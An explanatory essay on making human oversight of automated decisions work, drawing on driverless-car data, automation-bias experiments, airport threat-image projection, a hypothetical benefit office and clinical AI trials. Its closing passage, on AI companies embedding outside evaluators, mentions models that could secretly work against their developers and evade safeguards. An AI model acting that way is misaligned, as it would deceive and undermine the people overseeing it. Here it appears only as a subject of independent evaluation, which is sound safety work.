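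Choosing the human drivers for the comparison is harder than counting Waymo's crashes. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers estimate how many are missing, and the result for minor injuries depends on that estimate. The safety engineer Philip Koopman and other critics also point out that 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to compare deaths. US drivers cause about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.7 over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence about fatal crashes.

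These figures don't show that removing the driver made the cars safer. Waymo's cars and Teslas have different sensors and maps and drive on different streets, and Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, not with people supervising automation. A proper test would run the same car on the same routes with and without a person ready to take over. An attentive person would probably still prevent some accidents. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children, which most drivers know not to do.

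The comparison does count against one arrangement, in which the car does nearly all the driving and the person has to stay alert for the rare moment when it fails. Waymo avoids this without giving up human oversight. Its cars can signal remote staff for advice in confusing situations, and its engineers study failures and change the software for the whole fleet. This is close to the division of work that Gaube and colleagues recommend. Waymo could adopt it only because its cars could already drive well enough without anyone at the wheel. A benefit office would have to show that its software works well enough unattended before copying the approach.

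### Four conditions and 200 cases a day

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person needs four things to oversee a system effectively: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They treat all four as matters of degree. For example, a factory worker beside a robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee member may only need the freedom to ignore a score.

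Suppose a benefits officer has to approve 200 of the software's decisions a day, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. In a working day of seven and a half hours, the officer has two and a quarter minutes for each.

No letter goes out without the officer's click, so the officer seems to have the power to change the outcome. But Sterz and colleagues would call refusal a "pseudo-option" if a manager routinely reinstated whatever the officer rejected. An officer who has one second to press "reject" also cannot in practice reject anything.

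Access to the facts means knowing enough to recognise a risk and decide what to do about it. The officer needs to see the payslip as well as the recommendation, and to know how the rules treat a yearly bonus. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. In this office, the mistake would show in the input.

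The officer also needs time to look at the payslip. Suppose, as before, that opening a payslip takes two minutes and reveals half of all errors. Checking every case would take 400 of the day's 450 minutes and find 10 of the 20 wrong decisions. Correcting those 10, at 15 minutes each, would bring the total to 550 minutes. Even without breaks or interruptions, the officer could handle only about 160 cases a day this way, and half of the wrong decisions would still be issued.

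Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which requires attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of driverless cars, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. They consider this oversight ineffective, however conscientious the person is. The officer's day is busier but just as repetitive. By the 150th file, the officer may sincerely intend to read the payslip but click before doing so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to job design, arguing that overseers need stimulating work and some freedom in how they do it.

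Fitting intentions are the hardest condition for a law to guarantee. An officer who wants to protect tenants may also want to keep a job in which managers count closed cases. Sterz and colleagues call it a role conflict when the same person has to make decisions and guard against their risks. They add that accountability can improve oversight or weaken it. Having to explain decisions may make people more careful, but officers who must write a report only when they overrule the software have a reason to agree with it.

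On these criteria, the officer is not an effective overseer at 200 cases a day. Even with more authority, better information and fairer performance measures, the officer would still have too little time to use them.

Meeting all four conditions would not guarantee good results either. The conditions describe someone who can reduce harm, but they do not measure how much harm that person prevents, so they are more useful for showing why oversight will fail than for proving that it works. An officer with 60 cases a day, full authority and the best intentions could still correct 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly change 5 per cent of the right decisions.

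These conditions also help to decide who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to change it, knew enough about the situation and were in control of what they did. Some people seem to share this intuition. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had a choice. Their feelings do not establish who was responsible, and an officer who never opened a payslip could make the same excuse. But if a tenant loses the rent money because an officer had two minutes to find a bonus, the managers who set the number at 200 are more responsible than the officer who missed it.

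## Arranging the work so that people keep checking

Premise 4 is that known practices would prevent much of the harm. Some of those practices change the checker's job once a system is in use. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 such measures, in six groups, for people who oversee AI agents. Most would also suit a benefit office. The table gives one example from each group and the main weakness it addresses, though many measures address several.

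| Group | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own answer before seeing the system's | Automation bias |
| Choice of decisions | Reviewers approve related actions in one batch | Approval fatigue |
| Monitoring | The organisation plants known errors | Complacency |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI | Loss of skill |
| Scheduling | People take breaks and rotate between tasks | Tiredness |
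| Roles | Nobody reviews work they would gain from approving | Little reason to look closely |

Mitchell and colleagues gathered these ideas mostly from other people's work and did not test them. They present two as new. One is to track whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to track whether an agent's writing gets more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. Both are plausible, but neither has been tested.

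### Why explanations often fail

The inventory does not use explanations alone to reduce over-reliance on software. Explanations could help people spot bad reasons, but Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely study each one, and instead take the presence of explanations as a sign that the system is competent.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats the decision to check as one in which people weigh the effort against the benefit.

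Suppose the benefit software displays the reason for a refusal as "monthly income over the limit". To check this, the clerk has to open the tenant's payslip and work out the income, which is the whole task. If the software instead shows the payslip line it used, the clerk can see the word "bonus" in seconds. But this would not reveal the letter about the new baby, because the software never read it.

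Changing the form of the advice may also help. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a description of the case, their choices stayed unbiased. The benefit software could mark a file "pay differs from last month" instead of "stop payments", though the clerk would then have more to work out.

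### Answering before seeing the advice

Buçinca and her co-authors tested three cognitive forcing functions. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the three forcing functions, people either had to answer first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

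The table shows how people did at picking out the ingredient when the AI was wrong. Rounding affects the totals.

| | Followed the AI | Made another mistake | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown immediately | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Forcing function | 48% | 26% | 27% |
| No AI | – | – | 49% |

Wrong advice therefore lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points with an explanation alone and by 22 with a forcing function. Forcing functions roughly halved the loss, but it was still large. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the results don't support making people answer first over making them wait.

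Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which was 57 per cent with forcing and 56 per cent with explanations alone. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it. If those estimates are accurate, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. An office whose software is wrong in one case in ten should probably use forcing only on files where mistakes are especially likely or harmful.

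Participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On average, participants liked the forcing designs only slightly less than the others, and that difference could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. An office that chooses software by staff preference might therefore pick the version that misleads staff most.

Later results are mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays with AI advice, and eight of them had to record a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Answering first made them less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, those who answered first were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for those who saw the advice immediately. When the AI was right, the figures were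 94 and 96 per cent.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis didn't take longer, but their overall accuracy was no better. They revised only about 5 per cent of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Committing to an answer may protect people from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice in general.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained errors. Before deciding, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But the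 improvement was significant only in comparison with the "what if" question, not with asking nothing. When they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group asked about assumptions was less accurate than the group asked nothing. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

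*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that forcing designs still explain only the machine's decision, which may account for some of these failures. If a clerk writes down one payment and the software gives another, the clerk sees the software's reasons but no evidence for or against their own figure.

### Planted errors

A clerk who checks hundreds of files and finds nothing has little reason to go on looking. Airport security has the same problem, because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports deal with it through threat image projection, which works as follows:

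1. The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag.
2. The screener raises an alarm or lets the bag through.
3. A message tells the screener about a planted threat found or missed, or about an alarm when the machine had planted nothing, as Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe.
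4. The machine records the share of planted threats each screener finds. At many airports, EU rules require those below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport found 88 per cent of planted threats. Only 13.6 per cent of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command planted in their session. The comparison is unfair to the testers, who were not trained to look for such commands and did not know that any would be planted. The airport's figure still suggests that people can keep finding dangers in repetitive work if their employer organises the work for that purpose.

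Some planted threats are too easy to recognise. Screeners at the airport judged that 34 per cent showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners detected 88 per cent of planted threats overall, so even if they caught all the flawed ones, they must have caught about 82 per cent of the realistic ones. A follow-up study, *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), found visible flaws in about one image in six, with a small effect on detection.

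The study did not include screeners who worked without planted threats, so the 88 per cent figure does not show how much the planting helps. The case that it helps is indirect. People miss more threats when threats are rare, and screeners would get almost no feedback without the planted ones.

A benefit office could copy a closed file, insert a mistake, and put the copy in the clerk's queue. It would have to pay someone to prepare realistic mistakes and make sure the office never sent a letter based on one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted mistake could trigger a break, a change of task or more training.

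### Handing the task back

In the 1990s, human-factors researchers tried giving an automated task back to people for short periods, an approach called adaptive automation. In a flight-simulator experiment that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy published in 1996, people steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. Halfway through, some of them took over the monitoring for ten minutes. After they handed it back, they noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had never done the monitoring.

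That result concerns complacency rather than lost skill, since people don't forget how to read an engine gauge within an hour. To preserve skills over months, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their work without AI. This may not be enough. If AI caused the drop in detection during colonoscopies in Poland, working without it on some days did not prevent the drop.

An office can also use unaided work to learn how often the software is wrong. The clerk decides some files before the software's answer appears, and someone then investigates each disagreement. This takes more work than ordinary checking because the clerk has to do the whole task.

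### Fewer approvals, better chosen

An obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people for fewer approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an organisation first define what the system may do alone, and let automatic checks handle anything that needs no judgement. An AI agent can then complete a self-contained task and show the user all its changes together. The user can judge whether the changes make sense as a whole, which is hard to do when requests come one by one.

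The evidence for reviewing work in batches is thin, and Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on a website whose author is anonymous. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which extra friction or handing over only some of an agent's steps changed how much people relied on the agent, but such changes are not always improvements. Batches can also grow so large that people skim them. Reviewing in batches also doesn't help with irreversible actions, such as sending out a password, which a person has to approve beforehand.

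A benefit office can choose which files a person reads. The officer with 200 decisions a day, 20 of them wrong, has time to check only about 160 files and so finds 8 errors. Suppose instead that the office selects the 100 files with irregular pay, an enclosed letter or a proposed cut in payments, and that these contain 16 of the 20 errors. The officer, working at the same speed, again finds 8 errors, but in 320 minutes instead of 440.

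The other 100 files go out with no human check, and the office has to be honest about that. It also has to test whether errors are concentrated in the files it picks for checking. If errors were spread evenly, the officer would find only 5 of them.

### Roles, breaks and rewards

The clerk who stopped opening payslips acted sensibly, because a mistake would mostly hurt the tenants. To change the clerk's incentives, Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers choose reviewers who know the work, keep them separate from people who benefit when the system's output is approved, and drop targets that reward sheer volume.

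Planted errors can also make checking worthwhile for the clerk. With software that is wrong once in 1,000 files, opening a payslip takes 2 minutes and saves the clerk only 0.3 minutes on average. Suppose the office also plants an error in one file in 50, and a clerk who misses one has to do three hours of retraining. Since a check catches half of all errors, it saves the clerk a further 0.02 × 0.5 × 180 = 1.8 minutes on average. The total saving of 2.1 minutes is slightly more than the 2 minutes the check takes.

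Rewarding the wrong thing can do damage. An officer who earned a bonus for every AI decision they rejected would soon reject good ones. It would be safer to reward officers for approvals and rejections that hold up when someone else reviews them later.

Rewards can't keep a tired person alert, so Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. Breaks and rotation don't rely on people to notice that they are tired. But the employer has to pay for the extra time, and the inventory includes no trial showing how much these measures improve the oversight of AI agents.

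### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors and timing reviews are forms of workplace surveillance, and an employer could later use the data to judge staff. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to meet it. For example, if managers worry about quick approvals, an officer can leave each file open for two minutes without reading it.

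Realistic planted errors are harder to game, because the only way to find one is to check the file. An officer could still catch them all by rejecting every decision, so the office also has to count the good decisions that the officer rejects. Officers might also learn what a planted error looks like. At the airport, 65 per cent of the threats planted among loose items in a tray had a flaw or an implausible setting, compared with 8 per cent of those planted in bags. A benefit office could avoid this by reusing real mistakes found on appeal.

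The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. An office could keep results out of decisions about pay and report them only for whole teams, but then it could not identify who needed training. Staff are more likely to accept the measure if they know what the office records and who sees it.

### A week in the benefit office

Suppose the office with 200 decisions a day adopts three of the measures. It sends the officer only the 100 riskiest files to check, adds four planted errors a day, and has the officer decide two of the remaining files by hand each morning.

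On Monday, the officer opens the payslips in the selected files, finds eight mistakes and corrects them. In several, the software has counted a yearly bonus as monthly wages. On Tuesday, the officer approves a planted file with the same mistake. A message immediately explains the error, and no letter goes out.

On Wednesday, the officer works out a payment by hand and gets a higher figure than the software, which treated one month's overtime as permanent. The office adds overtime to the list of reasons for checking a file. The office was lucky to find this so soon, because only about one in 25 of the unselected files is wrong. At that rate, deciding ten files by hand each week would reveal a mistake in only about one week in three.

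By Friday, the officer has found 11 of the 20 planted errors, or 55 per cent. With so few files, the officer's true rate could easily be anywhere between about 32 and 77 per cent, so the manager would be wrong to rank officers on one week's results. After ten weeks at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 48 to 62 per cent.

The three measures slow the officer down, but the office still keeps most of the time the software saves. If a file takes 12 minutes by hand, 200 files would take 2,400 minutes a day. Approving them at a glance, at 12 seconds each, takes 40 minutes. With the three measures, the officer spends 352 minutes a day, including corrections, so the office loses about 13 per cent of the time saved. It would lose a larger share on work that takes nearly as long to check as to do, such as complicated code.

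By the end of the week, the officer has corrected about 40 wrong decisions, but about 60 others have gone out uncorrected. Many of the 40 contained the same mistake about bonuses, which the officer will have to correct again on Monday unless someone changes the software.

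## Developing systems with the people who use them and are affected by them

The officer who keeps correcting the same mistake about bonuses could instead help to get the software changed. Premise 4, that known practices would prevent much of the harm, applies to developing systems as well as using them. A common recommendation is to involve the people who will work with a system or live with its decisions. For example, Taylor & Francis' *We Must Stop Technology-Driven AI and Focus on Human Impact First*, which announces a book by fifty experts, calls for AI that fits people's needs, so that they do not have to adapt to whatever developers build. Few people would object to that aim, but it does not show whether involving people in development makes systems work better.

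### Who takes part and what they can decide

In collaborative development, people other than the developers and their managers share in decisions about a system, starting with the choice of problem. They may be domain experts, such as a lawyer who knows how benefit rules treat a bonus; front-line users, such as the clerk; affected people, such as the tenants; or outside evaluators, who test the system and have no stake in its success. Designers call it participatory design when users or affected people share in the decisions. The practice goes back to Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions and computer scientists worked together to give workers a say over the computers their employers were installing.

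Both who these people are and what they can decide matter. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US housing programmes, ranked citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She counted consultation as a form of tokenism because officials who ask for opinions can still ignore them. A shorter scale is enough for the benefit office.

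| What participants can do | Example |
|---|---|
| Give an opinion | Tenants fill in a survey, and managers decide what to do about it |
| Change the design | Clerks get the relevant line of the payslip shown on the screen |
| Share a decision | Clerks and tenants have to agree to the measure of success |
| Stop the project | A panel of clerks and tenants can refuse to let the software go live |

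User testing of a finished design gives people much less influence than helping to develop it. If a company invites ten clerks to try its software a month before launch, it may learn that a button is too small. By then it is too late to act if the clerks say that the software ought to read enclosed letters, or if tenants say that software should never stop anyone's payments.

### From choosing a problem to reporting incidents

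A full sequence has five stages, each of which answers a different question.

| Stage | Question |
|---|---|
| Agree on the problem | What should change, and does it take AI to change it? |
| Agree on the measure of success | How will anyone know whether it has changed? |
| Run a silent trial | Is the system right about the cases here? |
| Start small, with a stopping rule | What happens when people act on its output? |
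| Monitor and report incidents | Does it go on working? |

Suppose the managers of the benefit office want software because tenants wait three weeks for a decision. The clerks point out that most of the wait is for missing payslips, which a text message to the tenant might fix. The tenants say that a late payment is bad, but that they can lose their home if a payment is wrongly stopped. The office starts sending reminders and considers software only for calculating the payments.

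The managers want to measure success by the number of decisions a day, which is easy to count. The tenants want to know how many payments the office wrongly stops. Counting those requires someone to redo a sample of files from the original documents. It is best to agree on the measure before anyone has results to defend. Epic and its critics disagreed about the Epic Sepsis Model partly because they dated the onset of sepsis differently.

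In the silent trial, the clerks decide files as usual for some weeks while the software processes the same files without showing them its output. Because these files are still undecided, they can't already contain the answers, as old files can. Reviewers examine every disagreement and a sample of the agreements, since the clerk and the software may make the same mistake.

If the software is wrong in 10 per cent of 2,000 files, the trial will measure that rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. But if one tenant in 100 gets a yearly bonus, only about 20 of the 2,000 files will contain one, and perhaps two will come from school bus drivers who earn nothing in August. The software could fail on all of these and still score well overall. A tenants' group is likely to know about the bus drivers, and its participation can improve the test because the office can then add old files of that kind.

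The office next lets a few clerks use the software. Suppose that clerks working alone wrongly stop payments in 1 per cent of files. The office tries the software on 500 files, where it would normally expect five such mistakes, and agrees in advance to stop the trial if reviewers find ten or more. If the software makes no difference, the trial will still stop by chance about 3 per cent of the time. It will stop about 93 per cent of the time if the software triples the rate of wrongly stopped payments, but only slightly more than half the time if the software doubles it. A trial with more files would detect such increases more reliably, but would also expose more tenants to the risk. The rule gives tenants little protection if only the manager who bought the software can enforce it.

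After launch, the office needs incident reports to reach someone who can change the software. Otherwise it will correct individual cases but keep repeating the mistake, as happened with Robodebt.

### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina developed its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. The developers wrote a definition of sepsis based on data available in real time, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. They then trained the model on 42,000 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would meet that definition within four hours. While they were building it, a team of clinicians, administrators and data scientists worked out what staff should do with its predictions and created a web application that displays the patients.

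*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke put the system into use. Its 27 authors come from the hospital, the medical school, the statistics department and elsewhere, and include Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone". The list suggests that a wide range of people were involved, but it doesn't show how much each of them could decide.

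The evidence that Sepsis Watch helped patients is thin. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that in a six-month pilot, the system was available more than 99 per cent of the time and identified about seven high-risk patients a day. The review also says patients became more likely to get the recommended early treatment, but it gives percentages only from before the launch, when 62 per cent of patients got antibiotics within three hours and 90 per cent had blood cultures taken. Without the later figures, readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

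Even a clear improvement would not show that collaboration had caused it, because the new model and the new way of working were introduced at the same time. The same review mentions a later test of the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, another hospital group. Such a test can show whether the model is accurate elsewhere, but not what Duke's staff contributed by designing the response.

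Results for a different sepsis model suggest that how staff respond matters. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* reports that in-hospital deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced the model. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses reported telling a doctor of their concern, which they did in about 55 per cent of cases. But the fall in deaths comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to it. Nurses may also have been most likely to speak up about patients who were obviously very ill, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

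### AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship, see most patients. In February 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that sent a visit's notes to a large language model for comment when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice. An audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe responses, so safety was apparently not the main obstacle to its use.

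Penda therefore rebuilt the tool. The second version checks the notes automatically and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a warning the clinician has to acknowledge. Testing and feedback from clinicians led to several changes:

- The tool had first run its checks when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the checks earlier.
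- Red warnings about incomplete medical histories appeared too often. Penda relaxed the standard, so that clinicians would not start ignoring red.
- Clinicians kept waiting in case a warning was on its way. Penda added a green tick to tell them that none was.
- Staff who watched clinicians at work in every clinic found that the tool responded too slowly, which earlier testing had not shown. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

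Developers working alone could easily have missed how awkward it is to take back a plan. But Penda's quality team wrote the specification, and its leaders decided to introduce the tool. The clinicians could change the design but seem to have had less say over whether to introduce it at all.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a random half of the clinicians had access to AI Consult. For the other half it ran in "shadow mode", recording its warnings without showing them. In the first month, the clinicians with access got training but little other encouragement. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with red warnings unresolved, although only one group was supposed to see them. Penda then began active support. It appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told each of them how their rate of unresolved warnings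 compared with others'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with access and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest.

Doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with access to the tool.

| Type of error | First month | With active support |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
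| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so a better model can't explain the change between the two columns. But Penda was also making the tool faster and improving its instructions during the first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the change. The change is also uncertain, because the gap between 4 and 13 per cent for treatment errors is just small enough that it could be due to chance, and the benefit for tests became smaller.

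The study's figures imply that clinicians made treatment errors in about 57 of every 100 visits without the tool and about 50 with it. That would be a large gain for a cheap tool, but the raters saw only the written records. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so part of the gain may reflect better notes rather than better care. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13 without it. About eight days later, 3.8 per cent of the patients reached by phone in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

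The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who could see the warnings, and hardly changed among those who couldn't. People who get specific feedback on their own work seem to learn from it, unlike a clerk who only approves finished decisions. Korom and colleagues did not test whether these clinicians would still do better without the tool.

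The shadow mode also shows an ethical problem with silent trials. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which AI Consult had recorded several red warnings that the clinician could not see. Penda's reviewers thought the warnings might have made a difference if the clinician had seen and followed them. Nobody knew at the time whether the tool improved care, and that uncertainty is the usual justification for withholding something in a trial. Still, planners can decide beforehand who, if anyone, will watch the hidden output for emergencies, though intervening would make the results slightly harder to interpret.

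Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial of 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers published in 2026. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients were in the AI group. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

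Agweyu and colleagues introduced no extra incentives to use the tool, and many clinicians did not follow its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 per cent safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20 per cent fully, 57 per cent partly and 23 per cent not at all, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. The trial may therefore have found little benefit because clinicians used only part of the advice. It may also be that better advice rarely changes the outcome when 98 per cent of patients avoid treatment failure anyway. Researchers could test these explanations by giving some clinics the tool alone and others the tool with coaching, then tracking patients' outcomes in both groups.

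Njeri, a clinical officer, says the tool helped her notice an infant's possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026). Her story can't establish how often the tool helps in this way, but the trial doesn't rule out such benefits. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

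### MASAI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, is the best example of testing in stages. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to a new arrangement in which AI software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how one radiologist then read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read the high-risk ones, with the software also supporting their decisions.

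In an earlier study, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on old mammograms of 429 women who had later developed cancer between screenings. Two experienced radiologists judged whether each cancer had been visible and whether the system had marked the right place. Checking the location is sensible because a system could give a high score for the wrong reason.

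MASAI's protocol then set out three analyses. The first was an interim safety check on 80,033 women, meant to make sure that detection had not fallen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and that the false positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. The difference in detection was not statistically significant.

The later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with standard reading, and that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, since some would never have caused trouble. Most of the extra cancers were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign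 of real benefit.

The latest analysis counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Their number should have risen if radiologists had missed more cancers because they were reading less, but it was 12 per cent lower with AI. The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse, and the 12 per cent difference could be chance. Women therefore seem to have been no worse off when radiologists read less. The results do not yet show whether fewer women will die of cancer.

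MASAI compares two ways of reading mammograms, so it can't show whether radiologists' involvement in development made any difference. Better software explains part of results like these, but apparently not all. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography model. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. The paper suggests that such software may be nearing a limit in accuracy on its own, and that the remaining problem may be how to combine it with radiologists. If so, radiologists' knowledge of their own work will matter more.

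Together, the three cases are good evidence for testing in stages, and AI Consult adds moderate evidence for supporting users. None of them isolates the effect of collaboration. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to give the same model to twenty clinics, let staff and patients adapt it in ten of them, and keep the supplier's standard version in the other ten.

### Participation as unpaid work, or as a cover

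In the AI Consult study, patients consented to the use of their data and answered follow-up calls, while clinicians got the tool changed. Mona Sloane and three co-authors warned in 2020, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, that people can take part in AI development without gaining anything from it. In their view, participation is often unrecognised work. Someone who picks out traffic lights to prove they are human may be labelling images for a company, unpaid and perhaps unaware of it. The paper also warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look legitimate. For example, if the benefit office held a tenants' meeting after signing the software contract, the meeting could make the decision look legitimate even though the tenants had no chance to affect it.

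These critics object to bad participation and want better forms of it. In an earlier co-written article, *AI’s social sciences deficit*, Sloane also urged technologists to make full use of the social sciences, which would bring more outsiders into development. Defenders of participation can reply that organisations can pay people for their time. Paying ten tenants $100 per meeting for six meetings would cost the office $6,000. Organisations can also answer the charge that they use participation as cover by publishing what participants asked for and what changed as a result, as Penda partly does in its account of its redesign.

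Even with payment and publicity, a panel that meets on weekday afternoons will miss tenants who work then, and tenants may disagree about whether speed or accuracy matters more. The office could reduce this problem by paying for evening meetings and testing the panel's claims on a random sample of files. Tenants are the best judges of how much harm a wrongly stopped payment does, but not of how often the software makes that mistake, which the silent trial can measure.

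Robodebt is a good argument for giving participants real power. A student on an advisory panel could have pointed out the flaw in averaging income, but officials went ahead despite earlier warnings about it, so one more warning might not have changed anything. A panel with the power to block the scheme might have stopped it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators are participants too, and leading AI companies have promised them more access. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. These pledges require little of either company until it carries them out.

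Anthropic announced its first step on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. The six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains.

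Only METR has employee-level access so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. The arrangement with METR still seems close to what Amodei promised, though most of the information about it comes from Anthropic.

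OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
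- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
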